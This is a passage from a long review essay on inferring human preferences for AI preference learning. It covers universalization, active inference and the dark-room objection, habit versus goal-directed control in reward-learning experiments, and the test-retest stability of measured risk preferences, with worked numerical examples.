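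*Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (2025) uses κ in a model of taxation. If taxpayers' κ is high enough, the model's ruling elite will provide public services where it otherwise wouldn't, because good services make people more willing to pay their taxes. As evidence that κ is above zero, the paper cites psychological studies, including a 2023 study by Kwon and colleagues in which people universalized without prompting when they judged rule-breakers. This is weak evidence about taxpayers, because disapproving of a character in a story doesn't require giving up money, as paying tax does.

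These additions are less arbitrary than the ω that Choi and colleagues warned about, because κ stays the same from one choice to the next. In the fishing study, the researchers fitted one τ and one b to two groups whose lakes had different thresholds, and the model matched the drop in approval in both groups. So a reward function can express universalization without a separate adjustment for each lake.

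A preference learner will miss this kind of reasoning unless it is designed to look for it. Suppose a woman refuses the hook at three busy lakes because everyone there would like to use it. A learner that tracks only fish caught and hooks used will infer that she dislikes the hook. It will then withhold the hook at a remote lake where nobody else wants it, and offer her an equally destructive net at a busy one. A learner with a term for universalization could get both cases right, but for each new case it would need information about who else was interested and how much harm they would do if they all acted on that interest. It would also have to infer whether she universalizes at all, since most people in the fishing study showed no sign of it.

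In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object more generally that a utility function cannot represent reasons unless its set of possible states becomes impractically large. It can record that someone prefers honesty, but not that she values honesty because it makes trust possible. They want models that represent such reasons explicitly, though they admit these models are still mostly theoretical.

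Rules that depend on past events are easier to handle. In an experiment that Le Pargneux describes, young children agreed to play a game with a puppet, which later stopped playing. They protested least when the puppet had first asked their permission and received it. A reward that depends only on whether the puppet is still playing can't capture this. For such cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest reward machines, which track a few relevant past events and change the reward accordingly. Here, the machine would only need to track whether the child had released the puppet from the agreement.

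*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) bases moral decisions on reasons instead of rewards. It follows the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who held that an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The framework compares the reasons of the people affected, and uses virtual bargaining when they can't negotiate. A machine built this way could judge the net the same way as the hook because the same people would have the same complaint about both. But it would have to learn what those complaints were, which it couldn't do just by watching people fish.

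## Preferences as predictions: active inference

The accounts described so far separate what a person wants from what she expects. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues propose merging the two in a theory called active inference. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next, and a person acts to make the predictions come true. A thirsty woman predicts that she is drinking water. She isn't, but she can remove the mismatch by fetching a glass and drinking. Her preference for water is thus a prior belief, held before the evidence comes in, that she will observe herself drinking.

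Active inference is part of a broader theory, the free energy principle, which holds that the brain tries to minimise surprise. Surprise here means −ln p, where p is the probability that the organism's own model gives to what it observes, and it need not involve a feeling of surprise. The theory equates what is good with what is probable, and Gershman (2019) explains the reasoning in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* Ancestors who were often in bad states, such as starvation, would have been less likely to reproduce, so evolution may have given people the belief that such states are improbable.

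### Risk and ambiguity

An active inference agent prefers plans with a low expected free energy. For a plan π, this is

G(π) = KL[Q(o|π) ‖ P(o)] + E_Q(s|π)[H(P(o|s))],

where o stands for what the agent may observe and s for the hidden state of the world.

The first term is the risk. Q(o|π) is the probability of each observation if the agent follows the plan, and P(o) is the probability that the agent expects of itself, which encodes its preferences. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are:

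KL[Q ‖ P] = Σ Q(o)·ln(Q(o)/P(o)).

The difference between a plan's likely outcomes and the outcomes the agent expects is 0 when they match, and large when the plan would probably lead to something the agent hardly expects. *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013), which presents an early version of the theory, describes this difference as the gap between the states an agent desires and those it can attain.

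The second term is the ambiguity. H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable an observation is, and P(o|s) is the probability of each observation if the world is in state s. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that the juice in her fridge has gone off. If she turns on the light, she will see whether it has, so the entropy is 0 in either state. If she looks in the dark, the juice is equally likely to look fine or bad whatever its state, so the entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. She has a 50% chance of seeing juice that looks fine with or without the light, so the risk is the same, and G is 0.69 lower if she turns on the light.

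*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) describes another form of the same quantity, in which agents choose plans for both their expected value and the information they expect to gain. A reward maximiser also turns on the light if knowing about the juice will help her later, but an active inference agent values that information even if it won't help.

### Fruit, chocolate and a mixed bag

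Suppose a woman has a prior belief that she will eat fruit at 73% of her lunches and chocolate at 27%. If we read utilities as log probabilities, her utility for fruit is higher by ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. She can see what she is taking, so only the risk matters. Choosing fruit for certain has a risk of ln(1/0.73) ≈ 0.31, and choosing chocolate for certain has a risk of ln(1/0.27) ≈ 1.31.

Suppose she is now offered a bag from which she will draw fruit with a probability of 73% and chocolate otherwise. Its risk is 0, because the probabilities she predicts from it match those she expects of herself. An agent that minimises risk therefore takes the bag every day and eats fruit 73% of the time. A reward maximiser with the same gap of 1 always takes the fruit, because it is worth 1 to her and the bag is worth 0.73 on average.

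Without the bag, what the agent eats depends on how it picks a plan. The usual scheme gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−G). An agent that draws its plan at random from these probabilities takes fruit 73% of the time, as does the noisy chooser with β = 1. *Predicting change* derives the noisy chooser's Boltzmann rule within active inference. An agent that always takes the most probable plan eats fruit every day. Records of choices between fruit and chocolate alone therefore can't distinguish an active inference agent from an ordinary one, but records that include the bag can.

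### When the two schemes coincide

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) shows when an active inference agent also maximises reward. It turns a reward R into a preference by making the expected probability of each state proportional to exp(βR). At β = 1, the woman expects fruit 73% of the time. At β = 3, she expects it 95% of the time. Guaranteed fruit then has a risk of 0.05 and the bag has a risk of 0.28, so she takes the fruit. As β grows without limit, she expects only the best outcomes, and every plan that minimises G also maximises expected reward. If several plans tie, she picks the one that keeps the most options open.

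The proof also assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world and infers hidden states exactly. Even then, the standard scheme is only guaranteed to find the best action when the agent plans one step ahead, because it evaluates fixed sequences of actions. Suppose a woman can have lunch at the canteen, which is worth 0.6 to her, or walk to a market where one of two stalls will be open. Eating at the open stall is worth 1, and she will see which one is open when she arrives. Her two market plans are "market, then left stall" and "market, then right stall". Each succeeds half the time and is therefore worth 0.5, so she goes to the canteen. A newer version called sophisticated inference assumes that she will choose well at every later step, so it correctly values the market at 1. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this version maximises reward over any finite number of steps.

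A reward maximiser is a limiting case of an active inference agent, one with infinitely sharp preferences. The experiments test whether people fit this limiting case.

### Fitting both models to human choices

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, gave 20 hungry people a choice between pairs of snack lotteries, in which every snack on offer was equally likely. If someone likes four snacks equally, getting one of them for certain has the same expected utility as a lottery over all four. But if she expects to eat each of them a quarter of the time, the single snack has a risk of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and the lottery a risk of 0.

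Participants did lean towards variety. When active inference predicted a clear preference and expected utility predicted almost no preference or the opposite choice, 75% of choices matched active inference's prediction. The preferences inferred from choices also correlated highly (0.90) with participants' own ratings of the snacks. In a second task, 19 people tended to choose options with more colours, although they would only get a coloured square on a screen.

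This is decent evidence that people like variety for its own sake, but much weaker evidence that preferences are beliefs, because a utility function could include a liking for variety. The advantage of active inference over expected utility can also be small. *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* reports that active inference explained more of the variation in choices for 21 of 24 people, but overall it explained 81%, compared with 78% for expected utility.

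*The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which 25 people collected apples. A safe path always gave six apples. A risky path gave between zero and twelve, with an average of 9.6 in one context and 2.4 in the other, and the context changed at random. Players could give a ranger one apple to learn the context. Active inference fitted the choices better than two basic reinforcement learning models, and participants strongly favoured asking the ranger. But someone who only wanted apples would have asked too, because if the contexts are equally likely, an informed player averages 6.8 apples after giving one to the ranger, and an uninformed player averages 6.

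The largest comparison, Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg's *Active inference and the two-step task* (2022), gave mixed results. It reanalysed four datasets from a game in which a first choice usually, but not always, leads to a particular second choice, whose chances of success drift over time. Active inference fitted better in the two smallest datasets, with 24 and 21 people. In the other two, with 197 and 36 people, which model fitted better depended on how heavily the measure of fit penalised extra parameters. About half of all participants seemed to value information. Part of the improvement came from modelling people's uncertainty about the odds, which a reward-maximising model could also include.

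### The dark room

The best-known objection to the theory is that someone who only wants to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, which most people would hate. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this objection in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*.

Friston answers that surprise depends on what a person expects of herself. If her model says that she spends 1% of her time in dark rooms and 20% in her kitchen, being in a dark room has a surprise of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 and being in the kitchen has a surprise of ln 5 ≈ 1.6, even if little happens in the dark room. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might well expect to be in a dark room.

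Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), accept that this would make her leave the room, but object that the same kind of explanation could fit any behaviour. If she leaves because she predicts she won't linger, then she dances because she predicts she won't stay still, and gives to charity because she predicts she will do good deeds. They compare this with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who held that reinforcement explains all behaviour. When people did things nobody rewarded, such as talking to themselves, he said they were reinforcing themselves.

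*Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) gives another answer, which doesn't depend on such predictions. It argues that a person who explores now will make fewer errors in the long run. That explains curiosity well, but Sun and Firestone reply that people also replay favourite songs, from which they learn nothing, and that a terminally ill patient may take the trip she has always wanted. They also ask how long the long run is, which Seth and colleagues don't specify.

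### Whether the theory could be wrong

Gershman finds that the free energy principle has no fixed set of distinctive claims, because researchers combine it with different assumptions in different applications. He doesn't think this is necessarily bad, as long as someone can check the assumptions each time. His more damaging point is that any utility function can be written as log probabilities. If a theorist chooses P(o) to match a person's utilities, planning in this way is ordinary decision theory in another notation, and it has the same old problem that any behaviour fits some utility function.

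Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* that the theory is highly testable. Once a researcher has specified an organism's body, environment and initial expectations, everything it does must follow from minimising long-run error. This would be a strong test, and it may be feasible for a bacterium, but nobody can list a newborn's expectations and derive her later donations to charity from them.

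Particular active inference models are easier to refute than the framework itself, because a researcher gives up most of the framework's flexibility by committing to one model. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025), for example, describes agents whose preferences change with the state they think they are in. All three versions of the model were a poor fit to choices simulated from a simple reinforcement learner.

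### Beliefs that act like desires

There are two ways to resolve a mismatch between prediction and observation. The thirsty woman can drink, or she can stop predicting that she will. Changing the prediction is often easier, so active inference must explain why she drinks instead.

People on hunger strike or a religious fast seem to change even basic predictions such as "I drink when I'm thirsty". Van de Cruys and colleagues explain such predictions by their precision, the confidence attached to them, rather than by supposing that evidence can't change them. Bodily predictions start out with high precision, and others gain it through repetition or from parents and peers. A hunger striker's commitment to her cause has temporarily gained more precision than her prediction of a full stomach. On this account there is no essential difference between a belief and a desire, and one can turn into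 the other. A child who sees herself as a maths whiz treats that as a goal, and if she keeps getting poor marks, she may revise it like any other belief.

This allows goals to change with the situation, as shard theory does. But precision raises the same problem as Choi and colleagues' hidden factor ω unless researchers can measure it independently of a person's choices.

Van de Cruys and colleagues also say that the predictions that drive action are optimistic. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone object that what counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants. An ascetic's optimistic prediction is a day of solitary meditation, and someone else's is a feast. They also point to pessimistic predictions. A man who knows himself may predict that he will drink too much tonight, so he asks his friends to watch him and takes less cash. If predictions worked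 as desires, this one should make him drink more.

I think the objection succeeds against the claim that beliefs and desires are the same thing, but the mathematics doesn't depend on that claim. G compares two distributions: Q(o|π), what the man thinks will happen, and P(o), what he prefers. Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, note that with expected free energy, prior beliefs about outcomes are not part of the model that generates predictions. So a hangover can have a high probability under Q and a low one under P. Other versions put preferences inside the model. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) presents this as an advantage for engineers, because they don't have to design a separate reward. Someone still has to decide which outcomes the machine will expect.

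### What a preference learner could recover

Suppose a learner watches a woman choose between two closed lunch boxes, and she usually takes box A. She may prefer chocolate to fruit by 1 and think that chocolate is 90% likely to be in box A and 10% likely to be in box B. Or she may prefer fruit to chocolate by 1 and think that fruit has those same chances. In both cases box A is better for her by 0.8, whether the learner calculates expected reward or risk, and she takes it with a probability of 69%. The learner can't work out from such choices, however many it sees, whether she prefers chocolate. It could find out by letting her look inside the boxes first.

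Ordinary utility models have this difficulty too, since they also combine beliefs with preferences. But a learner that took active inference literally might make it worse. The obvious way to separate beliefs from preferences is to ask the woman what she expects, but if her preferences are expectations, her answer could be about either. Gershman points out that someone born into poverty may think she will very probably lack basic goods. A learner that treated this as her preference would conclude that she wants to lack them, and might help bring that about.

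A safer learner would estimate Q and P separately, learning what she expects by asking her and what she prefers from choices whose results she knows in advance. It would then learn a utility function in logarithmic form, together with a liking for mixtures like the bag. It could also fit a different P for each context, such as the canteen and the cinema. In the 2025 simulations, five fits to the data from an agent with two sets of preferences all gave the same estimates, including a preference for hints of 6.0 in one set and 1.0 in the other. This is encouraging, but the data came from the kind of agent that the learner assumed, and a person may not be that kind of agent.

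## Habits, goals and what reward learning shows

Active inference and ordinary planning both explain an act by what a person expects to follow from it and how much she wants that. Psychologists call this goal-directed control and distinguish it from habitual control, in which a person repeats an act because it brought rewards before, or because she has often done it in that situation, regardless of how much she wants the outcome now. If much of what people do is habitual, a preference-learning algorithm that assumes they are planning will infer desires they no longer have.

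### Making the outcome worthless

The standard way to tell the two kinds of control apart comes from work with rats by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson in the early 1980s. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then devalues the pellets by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them. Finally, the rat goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, so the rat can't learn from new pellets that pressing has become pointless. If it was pressing to get the food, it should now press less.

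*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) summarises experiments in which rats, after moderate training, pressed less for devalued food than for food they still wanted. After extensive training, they kept pressing for both, which researchers took as evidence of a habit.

People sometimes do the same. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues cite, people with a stronger habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more stale popcorn in a cinema, but not in a meeting room. Perhaps the man who always eats chocolate at the cinema doesn't like it any better there than at work, and being there triggers his habit.

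### Stored values and planned ones

Researchers often model habits as model-free reinforcement learning, in which the learner stores one number for each action in each situation and adjusts it after every result. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off* gives the usual rule, which in its simplest form is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·δ, where δ = r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

In this rule, r is the reward that follows action a in situation s, and Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of whatever the person does next. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far one result moves the stored value. The reward prediction error, δ, is the difference between what happened and what the stored value predicted.

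Suppose a woman gets a juice worth 1 to her each time she presses a button on a machine at work, and nothing else follows. If α = 0.5 and the stored value of pressing starts at 0, it rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over her first three presses. Then a colleague tells her that the juice has gone off. She hasn't pressed the button since, so the stored value is still 0.875, and a purely model-free learner would press it again. A model-based learner knows that the button leads to juice and that the juice is now worthless, so she works out that pressing is worth nothing. However, she has to do this calculation each time.

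The prediction error became famous because of dopamine, a chemical some brain cells use to signal to others. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine cells in monkeys fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a light reliably came before the juice, the cells fired at the light and no longer at the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dipped. This pattern matches δ well, and it is the best evidence for the kind of reinforcement shard theory relies on.

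A dopamine response is therefore a poor measure of how much someone values a thing. The woman's first juice produces a prediction error of 1 and her fourth an error of 0.125, although both taste equally good. A learner that treated the error as the value would wrongly conclude that she had almost stopped liking juice.

### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a game in which the two kinds of learning lead to different choices. Seventeen people each played 201 rounds in a brain scanner. In each round, the player first chose between two symbols. One symbol led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and the other did the reverse. The player then chose between two more symbols on the second screen, each with its own chance of paying out. Those chances drifted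 between 25% and 75%, so players had to keep learning.

Suppose the left symbol usually leads to pink, and a player thinks that the best option on either screen pays out half the time. She picks left, lands on blue, and wins, so she raises her estimate for the blue option to 60%. If she plans, she now gives left a chance of 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 60% = 53% and right a chance of 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 60% = 57%. She should therefore switch to right, although left has just paid off. A model-free learner raises the stored value of left because it ended in a win. The two strategies predict the following effects on her chance of repeating the first choice:

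| Last round | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | rises | rises |
| Rare screen, win | rises | falls |
| Usual screen, no win | falls | falls |
| Rare screen, no win | falls | rises |

Players' choices showed both patterns. In the best-fitting model, the typical player gave stored values a weight of 61% and planned values 39%, but only seven of the seventeen players clearly showed both influences. Players also tended to repeat their first choice whether or not they had won, and this tendency became more important later.

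Daw and colleagues expected activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives a lot of dopamine, to track only the model-free prediction error. The activity also reflected values computed by planning, more strongly in people who planned more. The researchers suggest that planning may train the stored values, so that a habit would preserve the results of earlier planning. The scanner measures blood oxygen, so it can't show that dopamine carried the signal.

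### Planners with the wrong map

The mixture of strategies depends on how players think the game works. Players in the original experiment knew that each symbol led mainly to one screen, but not which one. Suppose a newcomer thinks both arrangements are equally likely. She picks left and lands on blue, so she now thinks there is a 70% chance that left usually leads to blue. By her reckoning, the chance that left will take her to blue again is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. If she won on blue, she has a good reason to pick left again. She is planning sensibly, but if left in fact usually leads to the other screen, an analyst who knows this will mistake her for a model-free learner.

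In *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners in the two-stage task* (2019), Feher da Silva and Hare suspected a more lasting kind of confusion. They recount in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task* that players in one of their experiments seemed to respond negatively to rewards, which neither model-free nor model-based learning predicts. They decided that the players had misunderstood the task, and replaced the abstract instructions with a story that explained the rare transitions. In one version, players flew on magic carpets that the wind sometimes blew to the wrong mountain. With these instructions, the signs of model-free learning disappeared. Simulated planners with mistaken ideas about the game behaved as if they were using a mixture of the two strategies.

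This is a serious problem for the 61% figure. But Feher da Silva and Hare's 2018 poster reports small samples for the two versions with a story, 21 and 24 people, and a vivid story might have encouraged people to plan when they otherwise wouldn't have. The opposite mistake is also possible. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), by the same two researchers, shows that under some versions of the task a purely model-free learner produces the pattern usually used to identify a planner.

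People might also plan in larger units. A player who wins after "left, then top" may repeat both moves as a block, without storing a value for left. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences* (2019) distinguishes this from model-free learning in two experiments and finds that people do both. So the research doesn't rule out model-free learning in people, but it does show that an analyst can't easily tell a stored value from a reasonable plan based on a false belief. A preference learner watching someone choose has the same difficulty.

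### Failing to create habits

If repetition turns goal-directed acts into habits, training people for longer should produce habits in experiments. De Wit and colleagues tried this five times between 2011 and 2016 and failed each time.

In their first experiment, students learned to press a foot pedal when a signal warned of an electric shock to one wrist. Each wrist had its own signal. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. On average, people reduced their responses to that wrist's signal by 74% and to the other signal by 2%. The longer training made no reliable difference. A second experiment replaced the shocks with unpleasant noises and gave one group 96 rounds of practice per signal over two days, with much the same result. In a third, participants earned imaginary coins until a "stock market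 crash" made some of the coins worthless.

The last two experiments were attempts to repeat the only earlier study that had created habits in people this way. Participants pressed buttons for M&Ms and for a savoury snack such as popcorn. In the final experiment, one group trained for a day and made about 2,100 presses on average, while the other trained for three days and made about 11,400. Each participant then ate one of the snacks until she wanted no more. Both groups pressed less for that snack afterwards, and the three-day group was no more persistent than the one-day group.

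De Wit and colleagues interpret these failures cautiously. People did keep making some responses for devalued outcomes, which might be partly habitual. Three days may also be too short to form a habit, since people in a diary study took 66 days on average, with a range from 18 to 254. The tasks mostly offered two responses, and rats that can choose between responses during training remain goal-directed even after extensive training. The test also can't distinguish a strong habit from poor planning, since either could make someone keep responding.

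Later researchers have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) describes a game on people's own phones in which longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation. The most engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they had more practice and more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a way to produce inflexible responses in about an hour, but roughly half the participants had to be excluded from the first version, and nobody has yet checked whether the results match people's habits outside the laboratory.

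I think these studies are somewhat encouraging for preference learning, because healthy adults mostly stop working for an outcome once they know it has become worthless. However, the change is unusually obvious when an experimenter unplugs an electrode in front of someone. Tastes and circumstances generally change more gradually and without announcement.

### Habits that store no value

The model-free account has another weakness. De Wit and colleagues point to two studies that gave people both the two-step task and a devaluation test. People who planned more in the two-step task adjusted better to devaluation. But their model-free scores, which are supposed to measure habit, were unrelated to whether they kept responding for the devalued outcome.

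Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig offered an explanation in *Habits without values* (2019). They propose that habits store no value at all. Doing something in a situation strengthens the tendency to do it there again, whatever comes of it. For the act a person has just performed, we can write the rule as

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α·(1 − H(s, a)),

while the strengths of the other acts available in that situation decline. With α = 0.5, the woman's habit of pressing the juice button grows from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, exactly as its stored value did. The two accounts come apart only if she gets less than a full reward. Had the machine been empty all three times, the stored value would have stayed at 0, but the habit would still have reached 0.875.

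Someone with only this kind of habit would be very bad at getting juice. In the theory, goal-directed control steers her early choices, and the habit forms as she repeats them. This explains insensitivity to devaluation, because a habit that contains no value can't respond to a change in value. It also explains why players in the two-step task tend to repeat their choices even after losing. The theory seems to fit the stale popcorn better too. If the habit stored a value, each stale mouthful should reduce it, whereas a habit without values strengthens with every handful.

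Collins (2025) tested the idea in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* by studying people's mistakes. Her participants learned which of three keys went with each picture, in sets of two to six pictures, and found out after each press whether it was correct. People can hold the answers for two pictures in working memory, the small store of information they keep actively in mind, but they can't do this for six, so a slower kind of learning has to help.

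There are two wrong keys for each picture. Someone who learns from her errors should, when she goes wrong, tend to pick the wrong key she has tried less often. People did this with small sets. With sets of six pictures, the tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that included them. In two datasets, people's later mistakes were mostly ones they had made before. Models that combined working memory with reward-based learning predicted that people would still avoid their old errors, however Collins adjusted the models.

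The model that fitted best in all seven datasets combined working memory, which used the feedback, with a slow habit process that strengthened whichever key a person pressed, right or wrong. The datasets covered 594 people, including children and people with schizophrenia. In one, the feedback was sometimes misleading, to check that the result didn't depend on perfectly reliable feedback. In simulations, the habit process performs at chance by itself. But if working memory leads a person to press the right key somewhat more often than the others, the habit process strengthens that key most, and she ends up behaving much as if she had learned its value.

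Collins leaves open that people sometimes learn values from reward. All her data come from one family of tasks. In some related experiments that tested people later, when working memory couldn't help, their choices fit ordinary reward learning. Other versions of reward learning might also explain the errors. Still, her result makes it risky to conclude that people have learned a value because their behaviour fits a model that contains one.

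Other recent work has reached similar conclusions. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) independently varied how often people made a response and how much it was worth, and found that frequency alone strengthened the habit. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) finds that people learned habitual sequences only through repetition. The dopamine evidence has also become more complicated. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) cites a finding that dopamine towards the back of the striatum signals how unexpected an action was, rather than a reward.

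The difference between the theories matters for preference learning. A model-free habit is a record of past rewards, so it is at least evidence of what a person used to enjoy. A habit without values is a record only of past acts, so what a learner can infer from it depends on what options the person had. If the woman freely chose fruit for a year, her fruit habit is evidence of her goals at that time. If the canteen sold only fruit that year, the habit is evidence only of what was available.

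### Values learned in rich and poor company

Stored values can mislead even when they come from rewards, because people seem to learn how good an option is compared with the others offered alongside it. Sophie Bavard, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues showed this in 2018. Their participants learned about pairs of symbols by trial and error. Symbols in one pair paid either €1 or nothing, and symbols in another paid either 10 cents or nothing. The better symbol in each pair paid out 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. The experimenters then put the symbols into new pairs.

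The better 10-cent symbol is worth 7.5 cents on average and the worse €1 symbol is worth 25 cents, so anyone who wants more money should choose the €1 symbol. People tended to favour the 10-cent one. Bavard and colleagues explain this by range adaptation, in which the brain scales each outcome to the range of outcomes in its context. The largest outcome in each pair counts as 1, whether it is 10 cents or €1. The 10-cent symbol then has a stored value of 0.75 and the €1 symbol a stored value of 0.25. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 2, a participant would choose the 10-cent symbol 73% of the time.

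This can happen even when the scaling is only partial. If the brain gives a weight w to the scaled outcome and 1 − w to the outcome in euros, the 10-cent symbol is worth 0.75·(w + 0.1·(1 − w)), which exceeds 0.25 whenever w is above about 0.26.

Range adaptation helps people while they are learning. In euros, the two 10-cent symbols differ by only 0.05, so with β = 2 a person would pick the better one 52.5% of the time. After scaling, they differ by 0.5, and she would pick it 73% of the time. Scaling helps a brain that can distinguish only a limited number of value levels use them well, which fits Lieder and Griffiths's idea that many biases are sensible ways to use limited mental resources.

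Suppose a preference-learning model is given a woman's choices from the training rounds, along with the odds, and assumes that she knows the odds too. She picks the better symbol 73% of the time in both pairs. The model infers that an extra 50% chance of 10 cents matters to her as much as an extra 50% chance of €1, and therefore that she values the two coins equally. Yet if she were offered both coins, she would take the euro every time. A defender of utility functions can fairly say that she wants money throughout and is mistaken only about the symbols. But the model can't correct for her mistake without data on what each symbol was paired with when she learned about it, and records of people's choices seldom include that.

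### When a repeated act is evidence

Suppose a machine is estimating whether a woman still likes the popcorn she buys at the cinema, and starts with even odds. Buying is worth 1 more to her than not buying if she likes it, and 1 less if she doesn't. If she decides afresh each time with β = 1, she buys with a probability of 73% if she likes popcorn and 27% if she doesn't. If she buys out of habit, the probability is 95% either way. The machine assigns a 60% probability to her buying out of habit.

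One purchase raises the probability that she likes popcorn from 50% to 56%, but ten purchases in ten visits leave it at only 51%. Someone who likes popcorn and decides afresh each time would buy it on all ten visits only about 4% of the time, whereas someone with the habit would do so about 60% of the time. After ten purchases, the machine therefore gives a probability close to 100% that she is buying out of habit, and in this example a habit gives no information about what she likes.

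Someone who loves popcorn would also buy it every time, so a machine that allowed for stronger tastes couldn't tell habit from liking by counting purchases. It would learn more from occasions when popcorn is worth less to her than usual. Suppose she comes to the cinema straight from a large dinner, so that skipping the popcorn is better by 2 even if she normally likes it. If she decides afresh, she will skip it 88% of the time, and if she buys out of habit, 5% of the time. One skip therefore multiplies the odds against habit by nearly 18, and her purchases on hungrier evenings then count as evidence that she likes popcorn.

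If she buys popcorn after the dinner as well, the machine should give her purchases little weight as evidence of what she values, though she may value the ritual for its own sake. The machine can also run this test itself by telling her that today's popcorn is stale, much as someone could tell Bob about the shortcut. Most of de Wit's participants stopped responding once they knew the outcome had become worthless.

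## How stable measured preferences are

The popcorn example assumed that the woman either likes popcorn or doesn't, and that the machine only had to find out which. If she has a stored preference, she should give roughly the same answer when a researcher asks again months later, uses a different method, or rewords the question. Researchers have tested all three predictions, most thoroughly for willingness to take risks, which economists usually treat as a lasting feature of a person's utility function.

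### Asking again

Psychologists usually measure stability with the retest correlation. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same place relative to everyone else when they repeat a test, and 0 if people's earlier places don't help predict their later ones. It ignores changes that everyone shares, so if everyone in a town became more cautious by the same amount, it would still be 1.

Researchers measure willingness to take risks by asking people to describe themselves ("Are you generally a person who is willing to take risks?"), asking how often they smoke, gamble or do other risky things, or giving them tasks. In one task, participants pump up a simulated balloon, earning more with each pump but nothing if it bursts.

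In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 such measures to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin, and retested 109 of them six months later. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data from 33 long-running panels, covering 579,114 respondents and 358 measures. They estimated each measure's reliability, the share of the differences between people that doesn't come from random error. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals.

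| | Self-descriptions | Reported habits | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) | 0.61 (0.52–0.70) | 0.60 (0.42–0.78) | 0.25 (0.17–0.34) |
| Retest correlation after six months (Frey and colleagues) | 0.68 (0.64–0.72) | 0.65 (0.52–0.77) | 0.46 (0.29–0.63) |

Tasks fit revealed preference theory most closely, since people make real choices, usually for real money, yet they give the least stable results. Part of the reason may be that people make mistakes in them. A cautious person who would normally take the risky option in two of ten choices will take it about five times, and look bold, if they don't follow the instructions and pick at random. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022) warns that researchers often misread such random choices as risk-seeking. The estimate for tasks also comes from far less data, about 2% of the retest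 correlations that Bagaïni and colleagues collected.

The reliability of reported habits varies widely: it was 0.91 for smoking but only 0.18 for ethical risks. The smoking figure is better evidence of stable behaviour than of stable preferences, because many smokers would rather not smoke.

Some people do change. The retest correlations fell substantially as the interval grew, especially for self-descriptions and habits, whereas random error alone would reduce them by the same amount after a week as after ten years.

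Evidence on patience and generosity is mixed. Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of experimental and survey measures of risk, time, and social preferences*, followed people in rural Paraguay for almost a decade. Their answers to survey questions about social preferences were quite stable, but their behaviour in experiments on risk, time and social preferences was not. By contrast, *Measuring time and risk preferences* reports that two choice tasks gave reliable results that were remarkably stable over time. The results matched people's reported financial decisions but were largely unrelated to their decisions in other areas.

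Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos (2016), in *Intertemporal stability of survey-based measures of risk and time preferences*, found high aggregate stability in six survey measures between 2013 and 2015. Individuals' preferences could still have changed, because the aggregate would stay the same if half of the group became bolder and the other half became more cautious by the same amount.

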